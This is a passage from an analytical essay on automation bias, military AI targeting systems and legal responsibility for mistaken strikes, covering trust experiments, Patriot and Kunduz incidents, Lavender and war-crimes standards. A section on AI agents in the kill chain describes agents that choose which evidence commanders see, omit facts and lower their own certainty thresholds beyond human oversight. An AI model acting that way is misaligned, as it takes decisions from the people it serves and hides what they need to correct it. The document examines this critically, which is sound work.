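A current record can mislead too, if the user doesn't know how often the software behind it is wrong. Suppose a program recognises 90% of rocket launchers and wrongly labels 5% of other vehicles as launchers. If a share *p* of the vehicles in an area are launchers, the chance that a vehicle labelled "launcher" really is one is

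0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |

The program is equally good in all three rows, but its label is strong evidence at a missile base and poor evidence on a busy road. An officer who knows only that it recognises 90% of launchers can't tell whether the label is strong or poor evidence.

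A confidence score does not solve this. A display might read "launcher, 90%" because the software output 0.9, even if nobody has checked that nine out of ten objects with that score are launchers. Even a score that was accurate at the missile base could be far too high on the road. An overall accuracy figure doesn't solve it either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives Maven's accuracy at identifying objects as roughly 60%. That figure doesn't distinguish between missing a tank and mistaking a bus for one, though only the second error puts the bus at risk.

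Many models' outputs also come without a reliable explanation. People can sensibly trust an instrument they can't explain if it has a good record, but an explanation can help them recognize a case where that trust is misplaced. An analyst who learns that a program identified a gun by its long barrel can look for signs that the gun is a wreck. For a building on a target list, the most useful explanation may have little to do with how the model works. A note such as "military site, last checked in 2016" would show a commander that the entry needs to be checked again.

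### What the user must know about tests

A user's judgement about an autonomous weapon is based on information only if the user knows which objects the weapon mistook for targets in tests, how often it did so, and how closely the test conditions resembled the area of the attack. The user doesn't need to read the code, but if engineers have changed it since the tests, the user also needs to know whether the old results still apply.

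Even good test results may overstate how reliable an autonomous weapon will be in combat. The ICRC warns that hacking, false signals, enemy countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other systems make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. The officer therefore needs to add a margin to the test error rate for what the enemy may do.

The developer may have good reasons to keep some of this secret, especially the weapon's weaknesses. A commander can still work with limits that testers have drawn from the secret results, such as a ban on use within a certain distance of civilian radars. A commander who receives neither the results nor such limits is relying on the manufacturer's reputation in believing that the weapon will perform lawfully. For the officer in the valley, one line saying that nobody has tested the munition near weather radars would be more useful than a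 claim that it is 99% accurate.

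## How advice from machines changes human judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer can know how often a program makes mistakes and still approve its recommendations with little thought. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, such as by striking a farm truck that software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no warning. If American staff relied on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike, that was an error of omission.

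People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Neither mistake requires dishonesty.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most worrying results. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

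The robot told participants in both experiments that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the first experiment still changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. In the first experiment, participants' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

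The participants were not soldiers, and they had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's answer. Those who kept their first answer were more confident in it from the start. This suggests that people defer most when they have little evidence of their own, like the officer who sees only a blurred shape and a label.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and those with the most experience were better at judging when to trust it.

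Later studies with military participants have found less overtrust. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the wings and tail themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These figures include rounds where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

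The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is weak evidence of distrust. The paper counts not switching as rejection, and the number of rounds suggests that the figure includes people whose first answer was already right. The study tested only errors of commission, because participants could not correct an answer when they received no advice.

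*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real targeting because it used a replica of a military decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. Giving participants more detail about the intelligence removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that reached the same findings.

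This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey software, but weaker evidence that they can catch its mistakes, because they could approve fewer strikes overall without rejecting the mistaken ones. More detail also made participants more willing to accept the software's advice, which helps only if the advice is good.

Advice from machines sometimes makes no measurable difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of someone approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had correct AI-style labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. In one series, cadets decided correctly less often when the person held a camera than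 a rifle, so accurate labels could have improved their decisions. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect. The cadets could see the scene for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a small effect.

The choice of participants may partly explain why these results differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker bias or none. But expertise doesn't fully protect against automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant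 automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice.

None of the military experiments described here tested people reviewing their hundredth target of the night. The results therefore give more reason to trust the judgement of a trained person who has time and a clear view than that of someone working through a long queue.

### Time pressure, volume and the order of options

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same face. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered once by themselves and again after seeing an automated answer. They relied more on the automated answer when they had less time. This non-military task resembles a common problem in targeting, where someone must compare an image with a record before the opportunity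 passes.

Fatigue can also make people overconfident. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people searching for undersea threats with automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired analyst whether they are sure may therefore get a sincere yes that is very weak evidence that the analyst is right.

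Software adds to the pressure by producing more targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty a day. Unless the number of reviewers also grows, each target gets less attention. Shereshevsky's main worry, which applies even if every target is lawful, is that software removes a practical limit on attacks. IHL permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything.

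Decision-support systems can rank plans as well as targets, so the order of options matters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the way a system presents choices can undermine careful judgement. If the first plan on a commander's screen uses a large bomb by day, the commander may start adjusting that plan instead of asking whether to strike at night or whether to strike at all.

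Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested how people respond to two conflicting recommendations in a row. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 48% of the cadets changed their choice. It then recommended protecting civilians, and 93% of those who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of them returned to their original answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect.

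The cadets may have been weighing a new argument each time, which is part of good judgement. But the study always gave the advice in the same order and had no group that answered three times without advice, so it can't measure how much the order mattered. It does show that a person's sincere answer to a question about proportionality can depend on which recommendation they have just read.

The slowest danger is loss of skill. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear of "moral deskilling", in which people who rarely make hard ethical decisions become worse at making them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some related evidence. It found that people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. The experiment used a short classification task, so the result shows only that people can absorb a machine's mistakes. It is still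 uncertain whether years of machine advice would weaken an officer's judgement of proportionality. If it did, an armed force might notice only when the system failed and the officer had to decide without it.

### Patriot crews in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and received no identification signal from the aircraft. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

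On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the defence department, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties over Iraq for every missile the batteries engaged, so even a small chance of misclassifying an aircraft was a serious danger.

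The crews' psychology is only part of the explanation. They believed that a missile was coming towards them, and if they had been right, hesitating could have killed them. The training, the classification rules and the failed identification signal had left them with little reason to doubt the screen and very little time to check it.

Distrusting a machine's advice can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling crews to overrule machines more often would not have saved the airliner, though it might have saved the Tornado.

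### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, Lavender scored each resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it about 90% accurate. Some reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

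The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. In a statement to The Guardian that month, it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The legal journal JUSTICE reports that the Israeli military has procedural safeguards and encourages users to be critical of such systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

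If they are right, the problem remains, but it now lies in the commander's decision about how much error to accept. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate has deliberately chosen a level of risk to civilians, and a careful reviewer who follows that choice may still approve many wrong targets. NZ Herald adds that reports to senior Israeli leaders did not specify whether intelligence came from human analysts or machines. Leaders who don't know the source can't adjust how much they trust the intelligence accordingly.

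The public evidence about review times consists mostly of anonymous testimony and official statements. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports of 20-second approvals, in a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The experiment and those reports could both be accurate. Soldiers may treat a few scenarios with suspicion when they know researchers are watching, but approve nearly all the names when they have thousands to review in wartime.

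### How many errors reviewers catch

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct one. The reviewers then approve all 900 correct targets, and how many wrong targets they approve depends on how many of the 100 errors they catch.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
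|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Half | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| One in ten | 90 | 990 | 9.1% |
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

In general, if the system is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

Reviewers who catch only a tenth of a machine's errors can be as honest as reviewers who catch half. Both look at every recommendation and believe that every target they approve is correct. But catching a tenth of the errors achieves very little, because if 10% of the recommendations are wrong, 9.1% of the approved targets will still be wrong.

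A senior officer would struggle to see the difference between the two groups from their approval rates of 95% and 99%. A 99% approval rate could mean that reviewers aren't checking the recommendations, or that the system is nearly always right. To find out, someone has to establish independently which recommendations were wrong.

Better software can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers halve the error rate in the example to 5%, but reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors instead of half. The share of approved targets that are wrong then falls only from 5.3% to 4.5%, so the new system is still an improvement, but most of the benefit is lost.

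### When an AI agent prepares the evidence

The reviewers in the example at least receive information they can use to challenge a recommendation. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents could take away much of their opportunity to do so. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents use a large language model to plan a task, call on tools such as databases and sensors, check the results and keep going until they reach a goal.

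Suppose a commander types, "We think there is a hostage on one of these trucks, find out which." With older software, engineers would have to define that search in advance. An agent could interpret the request, send a drone for a closer look, compare the video with intercepted calls and report the most likely truck. It would also decide which sources to trust, what to leave out and when to ask a person. If it remembered from an earlier search that shade from trees had changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, it might accept a weaker match next time. That would lower the level of certainty needed, and setting that level is partly a legal judgement.

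Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must form part of the explanation of why one target was struck rather than another, but doesn't claim that a person must make every decision. Most of that explanation often lies in how the data were selected and interpreted. If an agent does this work, a person who approves the result is reasoning about a case the agent has already built.

A comparable case is a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video proving the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor may have read the whole file honestly and carefully, but the officer's omission best explains the charge. Under the 2019 clause, people are to judge on the information available to them, and in this case the agent's selection largely determines that information.

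Davidovic considers three replies. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but an agent that changes its plans and retains information about past events may act in ways that neither its developers nor the commander intended. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent would process too much information for anyone to follow without a second AI system, which would also interpret what it monitored. The third and most obvious reply is that a person still approves the strike, but that person can't correct an omission they don't know about.

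The argument is convincing about omissions but is overstated if it means that human judgement disappears whenever an agent prepares the evidence. Commanders have always relied on analysts to choose what they see. If a commander already suspects the warehouse and asks an agent to collect records about it, that suspicion still explains much of the decision. But if the agent proposes the warehouse, selects the evidence and writes the summary, very little human judgement is left. Replacing a human analyst with an agent also removes a person who might have had doubts and could have explained them.

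It is uncertain how far armed forces have gone in using language-model agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that such an agent was at the centre of Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril that combines data from many sensors. But the US defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. Davidovic considers a ban on agents for combining battlefield data unrealistic. She proposes tougher testing, some rules that the language model cannot reinterpret, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

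### Which safeguards help

Training is the most common proposal, and the West Point results are encouraging, but they don't prove that training works because people weren't assigned to West Point at random. The cadets also did better than the public in practice rounds, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. An armed force could learn more by secretly inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would measure the catch rate in the example above, which can't be calculated from approval figures. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage.

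Showing uncertainty helps some people. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that such warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system. But the Australian cadets, who were also warned, made no measurable use of correct labels. People know what to check when a warning is specific, such as "often confuses wrecks with working guns", whereas a general warning gives them a reason to distrust everything.

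A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a second reviewer catches half of the 50 errors that the first missed, 25 wrong targets remain among 925, or 2.7%. But if both people look at the same picture and label, they may miss the same errors. The second reviewer should use a different source where possible, and should not know that a colleague has already approved the target.

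A minimum review time would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, if they could have waited safely. It would be much easier to apply to a list of names. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,170 hours, or less than three weeks for 60 analysts working eight hours a day. An army that intends to kill the people on the list can spare that much staff time, though some cases would need far more than ten minutes. A minimum time alone doesn't guarantee thought, because a reviewer can spend ten minutes looking at a screen that contains nothing useful.

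Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer. That is not enough on its own, because their own participants had already answered before the robot gave its answer, and most still changed theirs when the two differed. Judging first does leave a record of the disagreement, which an armed force could use to require a reason for the change or to send the case to someone else. This works best when a person can examine the target separately. It is harder when software has searched millions of records and found someone no analyst was looking for.

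The institution that sets the pace of work has to make most of these changes. A reviewer with 400 cases to finish by morning can't spend at least ten minutes on each one or find a second source for it.

### When machine advice improves judgement

People make serious mistakes without AI. They get tired and frightened, and they overlook reports. Software can search more images than any team of analysts and detect that a building marked as a barracks now has a playground. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes potential benefits for commanders who must combine a lot of information quickly, as long as they understand the systems' limits. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed about twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

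Saving so much labour could reduce civilian harm if the people it frees spend their time checking targets. Shereshevsky also accepts that AI may make militaries better at distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets. An officer who refuses a reliable tool out of pride and strikes a school it would have identified has not shown better judgement than one who uses it.

The system should therefore be compared with what people would do without it. Suppose analysts working alone choose the wrong target 20% of the time. If software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch only a tenth of its errors, the share of wrong targets would fall to 9.1%. For the same number of strikes, civilians would be safer even though the human review was poor.

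A tool that halves the error rate will still increase the number of mistaken strikes if an armed force uses it to attack more than twice as many targets. With Shereshevsky's illustrative figures, analysts who found a hundred targets a year would choose about 20 wrong ones. A system that led to fifty approved targets a day would produce 18,250 a year, of which 9.1%, or about 1,660, would be wrong. The armed force would not necessarily strike them all, and some extra strikes might shorten the war.

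## How a judgement is examined after an attack

After a mistaken strike, investigators may ask whether anyone committed a crime and whether the state broke the law. An honest belief that the target was lawful is often a complete defence to the criminal charge, but it protects the state much less.

### War crimes under the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the 1998 Rome Statute, which the United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined. The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In wars between states, it is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. *Additional Protocol I* sets a lower threshold, forbidding attacks expected to cause "excessive" harm, so a disproportionate attack can break IHL without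 being a crime at the ICC.

Under Article 30, the accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A general who shells a crowded market to frighten a government into surrendering may regret the deaths but still intends them. Opinio Juris' *A Rejoinder to the Incidental Civilian Harm Debate Part II* (2026) likewise argues that not wanting to kill civilians does not rule out intent.

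A mistake of fact is a defence under Article 32 only if it removes the mental element of the crime. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) argues that an honest belief that the target is military removes that element, even if the belief is unreasonable. On that reading, the officer who sincerely dismissed the munition's bad test report would probably not be guilty of directing an attack against civilians.

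In cases of clearly excessive harm, the ICC's Elements of Crimes, which guides its judges, adds that the accused must have personally made the value judgement that the harm would be excessive. Judges assess that judgement on the information available to the accused at the time. Read literally, the requirement would protect a commander who placed almost no value on civilian lives and so never thought the harm excessive. A court could still infer from a grossly excessive toll that the commander knew the harm would be excessive.

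### Recklessness and the Yugoslavia tribunal

The ICTY convicted people on a lower standard. *Additional Protocol I* lists attacks on civilians among its most serious breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". The Red Cross commentary on the treaty applies this word even to someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The ICTY adopted that reading in the Galić case. It later held, in the Blaškić case, that a person who gives an order while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it will lead to a crime can be guilty of ordering that crime.

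An attacker can honestly think that a building is probably a barracks and still be reckless, if they also see a serious risk that it is a school and fire without good reason to take that risk. The Galić judges excluded the merely careless attacker, who never notices the risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough outside the ICTY. The states that drafted the Rome Statute considered including recklessness but left it out, and the ICC's appeals judges rejected an attempt to interpret the statute as including it. Hathaway and Khan reply that the ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes, so its high threshold does not determine what other courts may punish. Article 10 of the statute supports them because it preserves other rules of international law.

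Jens Ohlin, a law professor, worries that if intent included recklessness, every lawful strike with foreseen civilian deaths would count as an attack on civilians. He would prefer states to create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. It seems courts could avoid the problem by applying recklessness only to the attacker's belief about what the target is. A crew that bombs a known headquarters, expecting two civilian deaths nearby, is not reckless about what the target is, and proportionality governs those deaths. But a separate crime would be clearer and would give soldiers fair warning.

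### Commanders who did not give the order

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if they knew, or should have known, that their troops were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so a commander who did not know about the crimes can still be guilty.

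Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute is of limited help with mistaken strikes, because it requires that someone under the commander committed a crime. If the crew honestly believed that the target was military, there may be no such crime. Autonomous weapons make this harder, since a machine cannot commit a crime. A commander who ignores reports that operators are knowingly launching munitions at civilian radars could be guilty under Article 28, but if the reports are that the munitions keep malfunctioning, the commander would have to be prosecuted for their own decision to keep using them.

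### Whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law

A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Fault matters only if that obligation includes a mental element, and lawyers disagree about whether the obligation of distinction does.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, addressed the problem in January 2020, after Iran mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. As Hathaway and Khan summarise his argument, an honest but unreasonable mistake will inevitably break a rule such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the attacker took every required precaution and was still wrong, IHL appears to excuse the attack. His example of an unreasonable mistake is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The crew honestly believed they were bombing a Yugoslav military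 supply office, but an outdated map had misled the planners, who had many feasible ways to check it.

The opposing view is that distinction is an objective rule, because *Additional Protocol I* prohibits attacks on civilians without mentioning the attacker's state of mind and uses "wilfully" only when it defines the more serious breach. Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah reply that an attacker "directs" an attack at something, which implies some intention about what the attack will hit.

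In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) rejects one argument for Milanovic's position but cautiously accepts the conclusion. States often pay victims of mistaken attacks without admitting liability, but Pacholska points out that they also do so after obvious violations, so the payments are weak evidence that states consider mistaken attacks lawful. A 2005 decision by the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia is better evidence. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but did not find the shelling unlawful, partly because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians. New Zealand's military manual goes further and protects a commander who "honestly believed" that a place was military, without saying in that passage that the belief must be reasonable.

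The table compares the tests for an attack that hits civilians or a civilian object because someone misjudged the target.

| What the attacker believed | Crime of attacking civilians at the ICC | The same crime under the ICTY's standard | Breach of IHL by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target was military, after all feasible checks | No | No | Disputed |
| The target was military, but only because the attacker carelessly skipped a feasible check | No | No | Yes |
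| The target was probably military, but there was a serious risk that it was civilian | No, on the prevailing reading | Yes, if taking the risk was unjustified | Yes, if a feasible check was skipped |
| The target was civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The dispute in the first row matters most to victims. If a well-tested munition destroys a civilian weather station despite every feasible precaution, then under Milanovic's reading the owner has no claim that the state broke IHL. The state can still choose to pay the owner. The argument changes little for most other mistakes, because somebody has usually missed a precaution.

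### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target while firing from its side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A German commander had ordered the tanker strike near the same city six years earlier. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical organisation that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. They were 24 patients, 14 staff and four caretakers, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016).

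The gunship was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners. Its intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres from the hospital. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016), General Joseph Votel says the aircraft had come under fire early in its mission. It moved further away, which made its targeting equipment less accurate, and the coordinates led the crew to an open field. They searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had received, and chose the hospital. The special forces commander who authorised the attack could not see the building.

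MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list at headquarters. But the crew had taken off in a hurry without that information, and a communications system failed during the flight. Just before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, but nobody there recognised them as the hospital's. The gunship fired 211 shells in 29 minutes, according to BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*. MSF staff contacted a command centre about ten minutes in, but the attack continued.

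US Central Command published the findings the following April (CENTCOM, 2016). Investigators had interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that nobody involved knew the building was a medical facility. They blamed human error compounded by process and equipment failures, and said that fatigue and the pace of operations had contributed. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigation did not find a war crime, because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

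The military identified sixteen people for possible discipline, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Five people had to leave Afghanistan. None of the sixteen faced criminal charges. The military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

MSF (Doctors Without Borders) called from the start for an independent investigation, and days after the attack its president, Joanne Liu, objected to anyone dismissing the deaths as a mistake. MSF later complained that it received the report only on the day of publication, after a two-hour verbal briefing, and said that many questions remained unanswered. It also disputed that a serious violation had to be intentional.

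The finding on honesty decided the criminal question almost by itself. Once investigators accepted that nobody knew the building was a hospital, the missing no-strike list and the coordinates that led to a field became matters for discipline and retraining. Under the ICTY's standard, a court would also ask whether anyone realised that the crew might have the wrong building and let the attack go ahead anyway. A prosecutor would want to know what the crew and the ground commander said to each other about the field. If they saw the risk, the urgency of the fighting might still have justified taking it. Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, thought that a commander who had time to reflect but did not care whether the target was military would clearly be reckless.

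The American finding was that personnel broke the law of armed conflict, and a test of reasonableness would have produced much the same result. Legal critics, including Sarah Knuckey, wanted the United States to explain why those violations were not crimes and what standard of intent it had applied. Their complaint seems justified, because describing how people "typically" use the term "war crime" does not identify the legal test the investigators used.

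The same question has arisen over the school in Minab. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the strike may be criminal if recklessness led to it, even if nobody meant to hit a school. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that investigators found a series of smaller failures, including that civilian-protection units, which had lost much of their staff, never reviewed the site. Many people can contribute to such a failure without any of them having the state of mind that a crime requires.

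### The argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that it is unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not predict, especially if they warned users of the risk, or to blame a commander for a decision that the machine made and the commander did not control. He also argues that nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

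Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic developed the legal side of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They argued that a commander's intent or knowledge would be difficult to prove, and that legal rules protect armed forces and their contractors from civil claims. They supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons but, as Pacholska notes, accepted that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy.

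Pacholska imagines a military base whose automatic defences detect armed people approaching at night. They are villagers carrying machetes to protect themselves from fighters who are chasing them. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. If no other check was feasible, Pacholska thinks the state has not broken the law. In the other version, the system fires without separate confirmation. The state is then responsible, even though the system determined when to fire, because its commander chose to use the weapon in a way that left out a feasible check.

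Sparrow's argument is strongest for a machine that changes its own rules in ways nobody could foresee. But a commander who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk, and if the risk is too great, the launch is the wrongful act. Responsibility is easier to assign for the radar-hunting munition, because people chose its target profile, area and duration. A prosecutor's main difficulty is proving intent.

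A weapon's known error rate may sometimes help show what an officer knew. If a munition selects a civilian radar one time in five and the errors are independent, twenty strikes have a 99% chance of at least one such error (1 − 0.8²⁰). A prosecutor could argue that an officer who knew this figure was aware that civilian objects would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer aimed every strike at a military radar. No court has settled the point, and Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, found that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

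Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, argues that the gap should worry us only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Kunduz supports part of his argument, since people made every decision there and none faced charges. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. She expects courts to pay more attention to whether people could foresee the risk and whether they failed to supervise the system. She also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. Investigators of some air accidents still focused on the pilot even as automation took over more of the flying.

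That could easily happen to the officer in the valley if an engineer had hidden the munition's failed tests. The engineer might be answerable for fraud or negligence under national law, and the state for inadequate testing. Convicting the engineer of a war crime would be harder. At the ICC, a person can be convicted of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and someone who hides bad results to win a contract usually has a different purpose.

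Honest people can therefore cause a wrongful death with an autonomous weapon without any of them being guilty of a war crime. The state can still owe reparations and have to correct the system. Pacholska suggests studying a rule that would not require proof of fault, like those that make people liable for harm their animals cause. Such a rule would help victims more than a criminal trial that ends in acquittal, but it would not satisfy Sparrow's demand that a person be responsible for each death.

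### The records an investigator would need

Whatever standard applies, investigators have to reconstruct the decision. For a strike that involved software, records would help them do this. Nasu (2025) observes that violations in war are difficult to prove even in flagrant cases.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the user saw it, including labels, scores and warnings | What information was available | Whether the user noticed and understood it |
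| The time of each message, approval and launch | How long the user had, and how long they took | Whether they used the time to think |
| Test results, briefings and training records | What the user knew about the system's limits | Whether they took the limits seriously |
| The user's reasons, recorded before the attack | Which judgement they made | Whether the stated reasons were sincere |
| Software version, settings, sensor data and target matches | What the system did | Why a learned model made a particular match |

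Timing records can disprove a claim of careful review, though they cannot prove one. A reviewer who approves 400 targets in an eight-hour shift spends an average of at most 72 seconds on each, so a claim to have read a ten-page file on every target would be false.

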